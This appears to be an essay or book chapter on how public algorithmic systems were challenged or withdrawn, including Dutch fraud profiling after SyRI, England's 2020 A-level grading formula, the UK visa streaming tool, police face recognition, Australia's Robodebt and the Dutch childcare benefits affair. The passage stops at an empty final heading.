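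Some public bodies did change course. The association of Dutch municipalities warned its members to stop using a separate tool called the fraud scorecard, though five kept using it, according to FNV. A year after the ruling, the broadcaster NOS found at least 25 municipalities that classified residents by profile, as reported in NL Times' *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents* (2021). Not all were looking for fraud, and some used profiles to offer early help to people in debt.

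The clearest evidence that the old methods survived comes from Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*. Its journalists asked the city of Utrecht whether it used algorithms to predict welfare fraud. The city used them in Overvecht, a low-income neighbourhood, with the tax office and national benefit agencies. The journalists then worked with the Dutch programme Argos and found that agencies had profiled dozens of other poor neighbourhoods in the same way.

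The risk indicators included having a partner abroad and having a baby as a single mother on welfare. The agencies also analysed water and electricity use, as Waterproof had done in 2005. The steering group that had advised on SyRI coordinated the projects. Officials flagged suspicious addresses using a risk model that had also played a part in the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax office falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud.

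These selections affected the people who lived there. A mother of three in Zaandam, a city near Amsterdam, told the journalists that inspectors had entered her apartment and warned that she could lose her benefits if she didn't cooperate. She said they searched the family's laundry, checked the electricity meter and asked whether her husband was having an affair.

Tijmen Wisman, the chair of Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten, said the coalition had objected above all to the secret linking of people's data, and that "these practices simply continued". The minister of social affairs, Carola Schouten, responded by announcing an external review of the steering group's methods. The case is close to a textbook example of a system returning. The ruling had abolished the rules for SyRI, but the agencies still had the power to exchange data, the organisation that ran joint projects still existed,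 and there was still political pressure to find fraud.

Openness has improved somewhat. Utrecht's entry in the Algoritmeregister, the national register of government algorithms, covers a benefits-fraud model that the city used from January 2021 to March 2022. In the entry, the city says it chose criteria that could not discriminate. This at least gives outsiders a claim to question, which SyRI's subjects did not have in any comparable form.

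### The Data Processing by Partnerships Act

A law on pooling data, which critics call "Super SyRI", came into force on 1 March 2025. It covers four existing partnerships. One brings together care, criminal justice and municipal services to deal with complex problems such as domestic violence. The others deal with organised crime, the integrity of the financial sector, and hidden or criminal assets.

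In *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), the Dutch government argues that without clear rules, information stays fragmented and staff are unsure what to do with it. In a case of domestic violence, for example, the police, a doctor and the municipality might each know part of what happened. The government says the Act sets strict conditions for combining such information and includes safeguards for handling it carefully.

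The nickname fits the Act's method, because the Act, like SyRI, lets many bodies combine what they know about a person. It fits the purpose less well, since the Act concentrates on serious crime and complex cases, while SyRI searched whole neighbourhoods for benefit fraud. Under the standard of the 2020 ruling, much would depend on whether anyone outside a partnership can check how it selects people, and whether someone independent reviews the exchange of data beforehand.

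### The privacy regulator and the tax office

The tax office had pooled data on its own for much longer. From 1998 to May 2018 it ran a database called the Risk Analysis Model (RAM), which let inspectors list taxpayers by any criteria they chose, including nationality. In July 2025 the privacy regulator published *Onderzoek naar RAM en de 'met RAM vergelijkbare systemen'* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), which relied on an audit by the accounting firm KPMG to estimate that inspectors had made about 500,000 selections. The regulator found that inspectors had processed data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way.

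The regulator thought the violations serious enough for a heavy sanction but imposed none, mainly because they had ended more than seven years earlier. The tax office was partly responsible for the delay, because it had avoided scrutiny for years by failing to register the system with the regulator.

The regulator also inspected six systems still in use. None let staff make their own risk selections, which had been the regulator's main objection to RAM. But it told the tax office to phase out two of them as soon as possible. Staff used one to export large amounts of personal data to Excel files. The other showed 18,000 employees almost everything the tax office knew about a person. The regulator considered shutting both down immediately but concluded that the tax office could not do its job properly without them, so it asked for a plan by 15 October 2025.

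The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2025), the junior minister responsible for the tax office, accepted most of the criticism and began cutting access from 22,000 employees to 13,000. He disputed the regulator's view that data about a person's partner revealed their sexual orientation. The government expects to retire the Excel system at the end of 2027, according to a letter published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate. Without a fallback, a system can keep running for more than two years even when the regulator and operator agree that it must be retired.

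People on the old RAM lists have fared worse. In January 2026 the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026) reported on 14 surviving lists based on nationality, containing 57,304 people. The tax office had corrected the income tax returns of 3,751 of them, and investigators found a legitimate tax reason for checking all but 13 of those 3,751. They could not establish that the use of nationality had been justified, because nobody had recorded the reasons for it. The state secretary nevertheless saw no grounds for compensation.

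The regulator replied that the surviving lists represented less than 0.25 per cent of all selections, too few to support general conclusions. It added that listing people because of their origin, without an objective justification, is discrimination even if they lose no money. The regulator's objection is persuasive, because the tax office should not benefit from its own poor record-keeping.

It is hard to credit the SyRI ruling with these developments. RAM had stopped before the judgment, and the pressure on the tax office came largely from the childcare benefits affair and later investigations.

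### Calls to end profiling

In May 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism went further than the court by recommending that public bodies stop their current data-driven profiling. The government had set up this advisory body partly because of the childcare benefits affair. In *Principes voor profilering* (2026), the commission advised public bodies to check people at random or to check everyone.

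The commission argued that predictive models repeat the bias of past inspections. If inspectors have mostly visited poor neighbourhoods, they will have found most of their fraud there, and a model built on those findings will direct them back to the same neighbourhoods. The commission also found that agencies often lack evidence that profiling works better than random checks. It argued that the algorithm register does not solve the problem because agencies decide for themselves what to enter.

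If a profile identifies fraud well, replacing it with random checks would disturb more honest people for every case uncovered, and checking everyone would take many staff. But even a modest number of random checks would show how common fraud is among people a model would not have flagged. The government never produced such evidence for SyRI.

Random selection would not remove bias from what officials do next. In October 2026, Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* on an internal analysis at UWV, one of the agencies that could take part in SyRI. According to the analysis, UWV's fraud unit had fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. UWV's board had received the analysis by the previous December, and the minister called for an investigation.

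To find such patterns, an agency may need data that privacy law requires it to avoid. *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (Monterie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the privacy regulator agreed that the tax office could use sensitive personal data in exceptional cases to check itself for discrimination.

The commission's advice has given campaigners new support. Privacy First (2026), one of the SyRI claimants, cited it in a letter to parliament that May. In June, Amnesty International called for a ban on government risk-profiling algorithms (Van Trigt, 2026, in *Amnesty International*). That month, Beckerman (2026), in *Motie van het lid Beckerman*, asked parliament to tell the government to carry out the commission's recommendations. The Dutch government (2026) has said it will respond to them together with the commission's final report, which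 also appeared in June.

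## The withdrawal of England's exam-grading algorithm in August 2020

On 13 August 2020, hundreds of thousands of students in England received A-level grades from an algorithm because the pandemic had stopped them from sitting exams. Four days later Ofqual, the exam regulator, told the exam boards to give each student the grade their teachers had proposed wherever it was higher than the algorithm's. No court ever ruled on the algorithm, whereas the coalition against SyRI had needed almost two years and a court judgment.

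Students usually take A levels at 18, most often in three subjects. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. Many university offers are conditional on certain grades, so a student can lose a place by falling one grade short.

### Generous teachers and cancelled exams

The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, announced on 18 March that the summer's exams would not take place. Ofqual had advised him to hold them with social distancing or, failing that, to delay them. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later told MPs that Williamson had chosen calculated grades without consulting it further, according to the transcript of the Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). The government also told Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years.

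Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have achieved, and for a ranking of the students in each subject. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the teachers' proposed grades would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent, and the share at B or above from 51.1 to 64.9 per cent.

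Teachers' predictions could be too high overall even if every teacher was honest. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how a student would do on a good day. Taylor gave MPs the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80 per cent chance of an A. About 200 of them would miss it in an exam, but nobody can say in advance which ones. An A is the best guess for each student, but predicting it for all of them gives about 200 too many.

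Some schools had also been more generous than others, so accepting the proposed grades would have disadvantaged students with cautious teachers. Ofqual therefore decided to standardise the grades, and tested about a dozen models on earlier years' results before choosing one.

### How the formula set grades

In most classes the formula ignored the grades that teachers had proposed and used only their ranking. It worked out what share of a school's students should get each grade in a subject, then handed the grades out from the top of the ranking down. The share came from this equation:

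Pₖⱼ = cₖⱼ + rⱼ (qₖⱼ − pₖⱼ)

The letter k stands for a grade and j for a school. P, c, q and p are shares of students who get grade k *or better*.

- P is the formula's prediction for this year's students.
- c is the share of the school's students who reached the grade in that subject over the previous three years.
- q is the share of this year's students who would reach it if they did as well as students nationally with similar results at GCSE, the exams taken at 16.
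- p is the same national prediction for the school's students of the previous three years.
- r is the proportion of students whose GCSE results the exam boards could find, taking either this year's class or the earlier ones, whichever proportion is lower.

To calculate q and p, the boards sorted students nationally into ten groups by average GCSE score and looked up how earlier students in each group had done in the subject. In Ofqual's illustration, 36.1 per cent of the top group got an A*, compared with 9.2 per cent of the second. If the 2020 class had the same GCSE profile as earlier classes, q and p cancelled out and the school's past results became its prediction. A stronger class raised the prediction, but by less if many GCSE records were missing.

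In this invented example, a school enters 20 students for history. Over the previous three years, 60 students took history there and none got an A*. Amira has outstanding GCSE results, and this year her teachers rank her first and propose an A*. The boards can find GCSE records for 18 of the 20 current students and 57 of the 60 earlier ones, so r is 0.9.

| Grade or better | c (past results) | p (earlier students) | q (this year's students) | P (prediction) | Students out of 20 |
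|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A* | 0% | 1% | 3% | 1.8% | 0 |
| A | 5% | 8% | 12% | 8.6% | 2 |
| B | 25% | 28% | 33% | 29.5% | 6 |
| C | 60% | 58% | 63% | 64.5% | 13 |
| D | 85% | 83% | 86% | 87.7% | 18 |
| E | 95% | 95% | 96% | 95.9% | 19 |

At A* the sum is 0 + 0.9 × (3 − 1), or 1.8 per cent. Nearly all of the gap between q and p comes from Amira's own GCSE results, because one student from the top group adds about 2 percentage points to an average taken over 18 students. But 1.8 per cent of 20 students is about a third of a student, which rounds down to none, so the school gets no A* and Amira gets an A.

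The student at the bottom of the ranking gets a U, whatever the teachers proposed, because a few earlier students at the school failed. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) found that the formula turned 28 per cent of the E grades that teachers had proposed into fails.

Finally, the exam boards placed students from all schools on a single scale and moved the grade boundaries so that each subject's national results were close to a national prediction. Students near a boundary could move up or down a grade. The example assumes that this step changed nothing.

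Amira's teachers had already ranked her first, so they could not have done more for her. Ofqual knew about students like her, and one MP put them at about 0.2 per cent of the total. Ofqual considered searching for schools that had proposed modest grades overall but had one student far ahead of the rest. Taylor told the Education Committee that only a person could judge such cases, so Ofqual planned to contact these students after they had received the wrong grade and suggest that they appeal.

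### The exception for small classes

A school's past results are a poor guide to a class of three, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight in small classes. It measured size with a kind of average, the harmonic mean, of the number of students this year and the number in the earlier years:

size = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ this year's students + 0.5 ÷ earlier students)

Students received their teachers' grades if the size was below 5, and the formula's grades if it was 15 or above. In between, Ofqual blended the two. A school with 3 students this year and 9 in earlier years has a size of 4.5, so its teachers' grades stand. With 4 and 12, the size is 6, and the teachers' grades carry 90 per cent of the weight. With 10 and 30, the size is 15, so the formula sets the grades. Amira's class has a size of 30, so the formula sets its grades too.

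The exception made statistical sense, but because teachers' grades were generous, it benefited students in small classes. Taylor acknowledged to MPs that it gave private schools an advantage. The effect was also large in subjects that few students take. In Latin, 72.4 per cent of schools fell into the smallest category, and the share of A* grades was 19.2 percentage points above the statistical prediction. In sociology, the figures were 10.6 per cent and 0.2 percentage points.

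Ofqual foresaw that the exception would raise results. It could have kept the national totals steady by grading larger classes more harshly, but decided that this would unfairly punish students for their class size. It accepted some grade inflation instead, and most of the benefit went to students whose schools could afford, or happened to have, small classes.

### Who lost grades

The formula lowered 39.1 per cent of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers had proposed, nearly always by one grade. It left 58.7 per cent unchanged and raised 2.2 per cent. Ofqual published the results by type of school on the same day:

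| Type of school | A or above, 2019 | A or above, 2020 formula | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent (private) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Top grades at private schools rose by about a tenth in proportion, much the same as at comprehensives. The private schools' rise of 4.7 points looked damning because they started from a much higher level. The contrast with the colleges is harder to explain away. Taylor agreed that Ofqual had known large colleges would do worse, and the committee's chair, Robert Halfon, pointed out that these colleges are more likely to educate poorer students. In Ofqual's defence, Taylor argued that the private schools' advantage would have been even greater under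 the teachers' grades.

Ofqual also compared students from poorer and richer areas and described the adjustments as similar. According to Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020), the formula reduced the share of students getting a C or above by 10.42 percentage points in the poorest third of areas and 8.34 points in the richest third. At A or above, the reduction was smaller in the poorest third (10.39 points) than in the richest (11.44 points). Ofqual warned against firm conclusions, partly because earlier research suggested that teachers overestimate disadvantaged students more than others.

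This finding is compatible with the complaint that the formula was unfair. Ofqual compared the averages of large groups, while Amira's complaint is that the formula held her grade down because of how other people at her school had done in earlier years. A system can treat rich and poor alike on average and still hold down the grades of thousands of individuals in this way.

Noden and colleagues, writing for Ofqual a year later, looked at students whose calculated grades were at least three grades lower in total than their teachers had proposed. Gender, ethnicity, deprivation and other personal characteristics explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in which students lost this much, while differences between schools explained more than 30 per cent. Black students had 20 per cent higher odds of such a loss than white students, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers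 compared students within the same school.

They found this reassuring because it suggests that Black students more often attended schools where everyone lost grades. But the formula worked on whole schools, and critics objected to students losing grades because of the school they attended. The analysis also left out classes of 15 or fewer, so it did not cover the small-class exception that had helped private schools. It is good evidence that the formula did not single out students by race or social class within a school, but much weaker evidence that the system as a whole was fair.

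### From the first warnings to 17 August

MPs questioned Ofqual about its plans on 10 June and published a report on 11 July (Sherwood, *The exams catastrophe*, 2020). That month, students taking the International Baccalaureate, an alternative to A levels, complained that an opaque algorithm had decided their grades (Tes, *A level results 2020*, 2020).

Ofqual's board discussed students like Amira on 29 July and 4 August. *Revealed*, Whittaker's summary of the board's minutes, reports that members were "very concerned" about these students but reluctantly concluded that they could do nothing defensible before results day.

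Scotland's grading system had changed more than a quarter of the grades that teachers proposed for Highers, the Scottish school-leaving exams. On 11 August, after a week of anger, the first minister restored the teachers' grades. Williamson raised the same option with Ofqual that day but preferred to let students appeal using their results in mock exams, the practice papers that schools set during the year. Ofqual's *Board Briefing* (2020) records that the government announced this as part of a "triple lock" while Ofqual's board was still discussing it.

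Nobody had worked out what counted as a valid mock exam. On 14 August, the day after results came out, schools and others told Ofqual that mocks varied between schools and that some students had never taken one (Ofqual, 2020). Ofqual's board decided that a successful appeal could raise a grade only as far as the teachers' grade, and published this rule on the afternoon of Saturday 15 August. Williamson objected by telephone, and the board took the rule down that night.

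Ofqual's board met three more times on the Sunday. According to the minutes of the first meeting, *Emergency Board Meeting* (2020), members already thought that issuing teachers' grades was "becoming the inevitable course". By five o'clock, two of the four exam boards had written to warn that they might not be able to handle the appeals. The last meeting began at half past nine, and the board agreed to abandon the formula within 38 minutes. Ofqual announced the decision on Monday and applied it to GCSE grades too, which students had not yet received.

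### What forced the withdrawal

Ofqual recorded its reasons at that final meeting. They included public opinion as reported in the media, the decisions in Scotland and Northern Ireland, the number of appeals, and the risk that exam boards would finish the appeals too late for students to take up university places. Ofqual's board also noted that Williamson's department would now cooperate.

Public anger clearly mattered. The Independent's *'Worst-case scenario'* reports that students protested after results day, and Taylor later told MPs that Ofqual's basic mistake was "to believe that this would ever be acceptable to the public". But the board knew of that anger mostly through the press, so nobody can separate the effect of the protests from that of the coverage. Williamson had already raised the option of using teachers' grades two days before results, so the English protests did not introduce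 it, but they made it much harder to choose anything else.

The mock appeals probably mattered just as much, because they removed the practical case for keeping the formula they had been introduced to save. Taylor thought the appeals would leave 85 to 90 per cent of students with their teachers' grades anyway, but the process would be slow and would not help students without a mock result.

Campaigners also threatened to seek judicial review. Ofqual took legal advice repeatedly that weekend but redacted the advice from the published minutes, so the advice's influence is unknown. It may have concerned the students' threats, Ofqual's own legal duties or its dispute with Williamson. Lawyers and campaign groups have an interest in claiming credit for a victory because doing so helps them attract clients and donations. Ofqual had reason to emphasise public confidence rather than the possibility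 that it had broken the law.

The MPs' formal scrutiny seems to have had less effect. Their June hearing and July report did not stop the formula from being used, and their toughest questioning came on 2 September, after the withdrawal, when Halfon summarised Ofqual's written statement as "Not me, guv". MPs may have put more pressure on ministers in private, but these records would not show it.

The exam boards could switch quickly to teachers' grades because they already held one for every student. Having a fallback like this tends to speed up withdrawal. Secrecy played a smaller part than in Houston or The Hague. Ofqual published its full method on results day, so critics could see the small-class rule and the results by school type. But that was too late for outsiders to check the likely results and demand changes beforehand.

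### What the students won and who paid

The remedy applied to all students, including those who had not protested or appealed. About 68 per cent of A-level students had at least one grade raised, and the few who had received higher grades from the formula kept them. In Arkansas, by contrast, only three care recipients received compensation.

The new grades could not by themselves restore university places that had gone to other applicants. Universities had spent four days filling places using the old grades, and many more applicants now met the conditions of their offers. Taylor apologised for the disruption to universities and to the following year's candidates, who had to compete with a year group holding unusually high grades. At least 37.7 per cent of A-level grades were now A or above, compared with 25.2 per cent in 2019. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, who had argued for teachers'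 grades before the board accepted them, resigned on 25 August.

*An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) compared the teachers' grades with exam results from 2018 and 2019. The teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average, but otherwise the patterns were very similar to those of earlier years. Private school students gained slightly more than others, and girls caught up a little with boys at A level, but the characteristics of schools and students together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in A-level grades. The evaluation found no sign that teachers had introduced substantial new bias.

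A defender of the formula could still object that the protesters replaced a more accurate system with a less accurate one. This is almost certainly true for the country as a whole, since nothing suggests that students had suddenly improved by half a grade. Nobody knows whether it is true for any one student, because the students never sat the exams and so, as Noden and colleagues acknowledge, there is no true result to compare with either grade.

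In tests on 2019 data, the formula came within one grade of the real result for more than 90 per cent of students in 51 of 55 subjects. This was less impressive than it sounded, because it counted a one-grade error as accurate and many students had lost exactly one grade. The tests also assumed that schools had ranked their students correctly, which Ofqual could not check.

The formula took grades away from students who had done nothing wrong and had no work of their own to point to, and even a more accurate formula would have done this to some students. About 200 of Taylor's 1,000 students would also miss their A in a normal year, but each would have written a paper that an examiner had marked and could mark again. Accuracy on average is a reasonable goal for comparing one year's results with another's, but it is a poor justification to give a person who has lost a university place. It seems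 reasonable that Ofqual finally gave more weight to the individual student.

### The visa tool and face recognition

Court challenges also succeeded against two other British systems that month. The Home Office, the interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications by risk. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged it with the help of Foxglove, a technology-law non-profit. The charity said the tool used a secret list of suspect nationalities, whose applicants faced extra scrutiny.

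Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) explains that JCWI's barristers also argued that the tool reinforced its own results, because officials refused more applicants from suspect countries and those refusals then justified keeping the countries on the list. The Dutch commission on discrimination later made a similar argument about fraud inspections.

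UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that the government promised in a letter of 3 August, before any hearing, to stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. Computer Weekly (2020) reported that the suspension would start on 7 August and the redesign would be ready by 30 October. The link between the legal challenge and the withdrawal is much clearer here than in the exams case. But HuffPost reported that the Home Office still denied that it had discriminated, and because no judge ruled on the question, the charity's challenge set no precedent.

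Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, did get a ruling. On 11 August, the day Scotland restored the grades its teachers had given, he won an appeal against South Wales Police over live face recognition. The police used cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people, and deleted the image if there was no match. They may have scanned about 500,000 faces at some 50 events. Bridges was not on a watchlist, but he had been near the cameras twice, and the police did not dispute that they had probably captured his face. The two Dutch writers had failed to show any such link to SyRI.

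He had lost in a lower court in 2019, but the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds (*Press Summary*, 2020). The rules left individual officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist, so the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 requires. The force had also carried out a deficient data protection assessment and had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, although the judges saw no clear evidence that it was.

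Bridges lost on the point that would have restricted face recognition most. The judges held that the police had used it proportionately, because its potential benefits were great and its effect on him was minor. The court in The Hague had struck down the SyRI rules partly because they did not properly balance benefits against effects on individuals. The Welsh force did not appeal. The court had declared the force's past use of face recognition unlawful but had not banned the technology, so the force could try again with clearer rules and a proper check for bias.

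## False debts and fraud accusations: Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and others

English students recovered their grades within four days, but Australians who received false debt notices from the Robodebt system waited more than four years for the government to stop it, and some will wait until 2028 for compensation. Dutch parents, unemployed workers in Michigan and people running British post offices also spent years disputing baseless accusations of fraud or theft. They eventually won large sums, but by then many had lost savings, homes or jobs, and some people had killed themselves.

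### How Robodebt created debts

Centrelink, the Australian benefits agency, calculates many payments by the fortnight. Recipients report what they earned in each fortnight, and higher earnings reduce the payment. From July 2015 the government compared these reports with tax records, which showed what an employer had paid someone over a longer period, usually a year. The system divided that total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

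Suppose Dana earned $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits. Her employer had paid her $13,000 that year, so averaging recorded $500 in each of the 26 fortnights, including those when she had no work. In this invented example, the full benefit is $600 a fortnight, and Centrelink deducts 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100:

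| While Dana was on benefits | True income | Averaged income |
|---|---:|---:|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $600 | $400 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,800 | $5,200 |
| Benefit paid | $7,800 | $7,800 |
| Apparent debt | $0 | $2,600 |

Averaging works for someone whose pay hardly changes, but many benefit recipients have casual or short-term jobs. Peter Whiteford, a professor who later analysed the data for the official inquiry, warned about the problem in 2017. He told ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that". More advanced software would not have helped, because an annual total does not show when a person earned the money.

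The system then sent Dana a letter asking her to confirm or correct the figures. If she did not reply, or could not find enough payslips or bank statements, it treated the averaged income as true and demanded the $2,600. Some demands went back to 2010, so people had to ask former employers for records that were years old. The government could deduct the money from later benefits, seize tax refunds or take it from bank accounts.

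Centrelink had seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to LSJ, a journal for lawyers. Robodebt made it routine and in effect required recipients to prove they owed nothing. Murphy (2021), the judge who approved the first settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, put the unlawful debts at no less than $1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

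Officials knew of the legal problem before the launch. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law. A paper for ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change. Within weeks, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said no new legislation was needed. Cabinet approved it as part of a package that ministers expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

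### The campaign and the tribunal rulings

Activists began posting about the debts under the hashtag #NotMyDebt on 26 December 2016. They popularised the name "robodebt" and set up a website where people could share their stories and learn how to appeal. About 100 Twitter accounts produced around half of the early posts, according to an article in The Conversation. The Turing Way describes an automated template for appeals offered by the campaign group GetUp.

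The website had published 1,231 stories by November 2019. RealKM (2019), a knowledge-management magazine, credits campaigns the website joined with getting tens of thousands of debts withdrawn from debt collectors and stopping the scheme's extension to aged and disability pensioners. It is hard to check how much the campaigners contributed to each decision. But they showed people who had received a private letter that many others had received one too.

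Speaking publicly was risky because the department released private information about some critics. The official inquiry later found that the minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism. Early news coverage was also unfavourable to recipients. Scimex's *From 'cheats' to 'victims'* describes a study of 42 articles, which mostly portrayed recipients as cheats in 2016 and as victims in 2023.

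The department paused the system in January 2017 to fix problems with its introduction. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that the system was operating lawfully. This made it look safe to continue, and the department resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

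The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, gave officials clearer warnings. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that debts based on averaging were unlawful, and he ruled the same way four more times that year. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the tribunal's first tier heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions.

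The department did not appeal against Carney's rulings or change the system. An appeal would have moved a case to the tribunal's second tier, where the outcome would have become public. The same issue kept coming up, though a department might reasonably decide that one small debt was not worth an appeal. The Canberra Times reported that the official inquiry counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with a debt because officials had used averaging. Another 114 decisions accepted averaging without considering the law that might have made it unlawful.

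Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The tribunal did not renew Carney's post in September 2017, although the inquiry found too little evidence to conclude that anyone had wanted to silence him. The article he published in 2018 setting out his argument, along with another tribunal ruling, prompted the Department of Social Services to ask an outside law firm for advice. In August 2018 the firm gave draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had it finalised or acted on it.

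### From the Amato case to the second settlement

Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized to pay a Robodebt, challenged the debt in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. In September 2019, during the case, the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. In November the government stopped raising debts from averaging alone, and on 27 November it agreed to court declarations that Amato's debt was invalid.

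Eight days earlier, the law firm Gordon Legal had filed a class action for everyone affected. In 2020 the government admitted that averaging alone could not establish a debt and began refunding what it had collected. It settled the class action for $112 million, including legal costs, on the first day of the trial that November. About 394,000 people stood to receive money, but roughly 202,000 others in the class did not, mostly because officials had calculated their final debts from payslips or other real income records.

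When Murphy approved the deal in June 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known they were acting unlawfully, and he preferred to believe it was a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. But after the government lost the 2022 election, its successor set up a Royal Commission, an inquiry with the power to demand documents and question witnesses. The Attorney-General's Department *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records that the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide that the scheme had no legal basis.

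In 2024, thousands of newly public documents gave two members of the class grounds to seek an appeal against the first settlement. They wanted to bring a claim for misfeasance in public office, which applies when an official knowingly or recklessly acts unlawfully and knows of, or recklessly disregards, the likely harm. The government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation without admitting liability. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) approved the agreement on 23 June 2026 and set the old settlement aside.

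The first settlement was small for the wrong done because the claimants had agreed to it without seeing the most damaging documents. But waiting would also have been risky, because nobody could count on a change of government and the lawsuit had not uncovered those documents.

Under the new settlement, people who repaid an unlawful debt can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving further loss. People who paid nothing can receive $1,000 if they show the debt harmed them. Claimants can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Close relatives can claim for the first time if a Robodebt contributed to a death and the death made them ill.

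Unlike in 2021, people had to register. About 125,000 did, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Even if all of them qualify, they make up less than a third of the people who received unlawful debts. One objector had told the court that vulnerable people might not realise they needed to register this time. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

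According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, the fixed payments are expected to end in March 2027 and the individually assessed ones to start in mid-2028. The New Daily puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, which is more than ministers had expected the whole package to save.

Individual officials have faced few consequences. In March 2026, the anti-corruption commission found that two of the six people the inquiry had referred to it, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, partly because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made to investigators.

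### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Robodebt's calculations produced debts that people did not owe. In the Netherlands, an algorithm helped choose whom to investigate, but the enormous debts came from officials applying a harsh rule to small mistakes.

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and calculates the final amount after the year ends. In 2013 a scandal over benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs put it under pressure to be stricter. It used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff checked those with high scores. Blokker's *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal* says the indicators included the distance between a family's home and the childcare provider, and whether a parent had a foreign background. In 2020 the Dutch privacy regulator found that the tax office had unlawfully discriminated by using nationality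 to select people for checks. The tax office's risk model was separate from SyRI, although Blokker's article treats the affair as a use of that system.

The debts were so large because of an all-or-nothing rule. Say a hypothetical family's childcare costs €11,000 a year. The allowance covers €10,000 and the parents must pay the other €1,000, but they can prove paying only €800. A proportionate response might be to reclaim €200, but the tax office could reclaim the entire €10,000. Several years of such demands could ruin a family. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, so parents who appealed often lost.

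Officials made matters worse by stopping payments before parents could respond, giving no proper reasons and withholding files. They also refused affordable repayment plans to people they judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence. In some of the best-known cases, inspectors first suspected a childminding agency and then treated all its customers as suspects, so those families could have lost their allowance even without a risk score.

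Removing nationality from the model would therefore have spared some families a discriminatory check but left the ruinous penalty in place. Under a fair repayment rule, each wrongful check would have done much less damage, though foreign parents would still have faced more of them than other parents. Preventing the harm required both changes, as well as officials willing to listen to parents.

The lawyer Eva González Pérez noticed that the tax office had stopped payments to many customers of her husband's childminding agency, and she began representing them in 2014. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017. The journalists Jan Kleinnijenhuis of *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of RTL Nieuws then uncovered more cases. Meanwhile, two MPs from different parties, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed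 the tax office, ministers, parliament itself and the courts.

The Dutch cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and stayed in office, so the resignation was a weaker sanction than it first appeared.

The government had meanwhile promised each wronged family €30,000, whatever its loss. A flat sum saves families from documenting every cost, but it overpays some and falls far short for others, who must then apply for more. According to Blokker, more than 35,000 parents were involved. Almost 70,000 people applied for compensation, and officials had to check each claim. In 2025 many recognised victims were still waiting for a decision on their additional losses, and the work continued into 2026.

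### Michigan and the British Post Office

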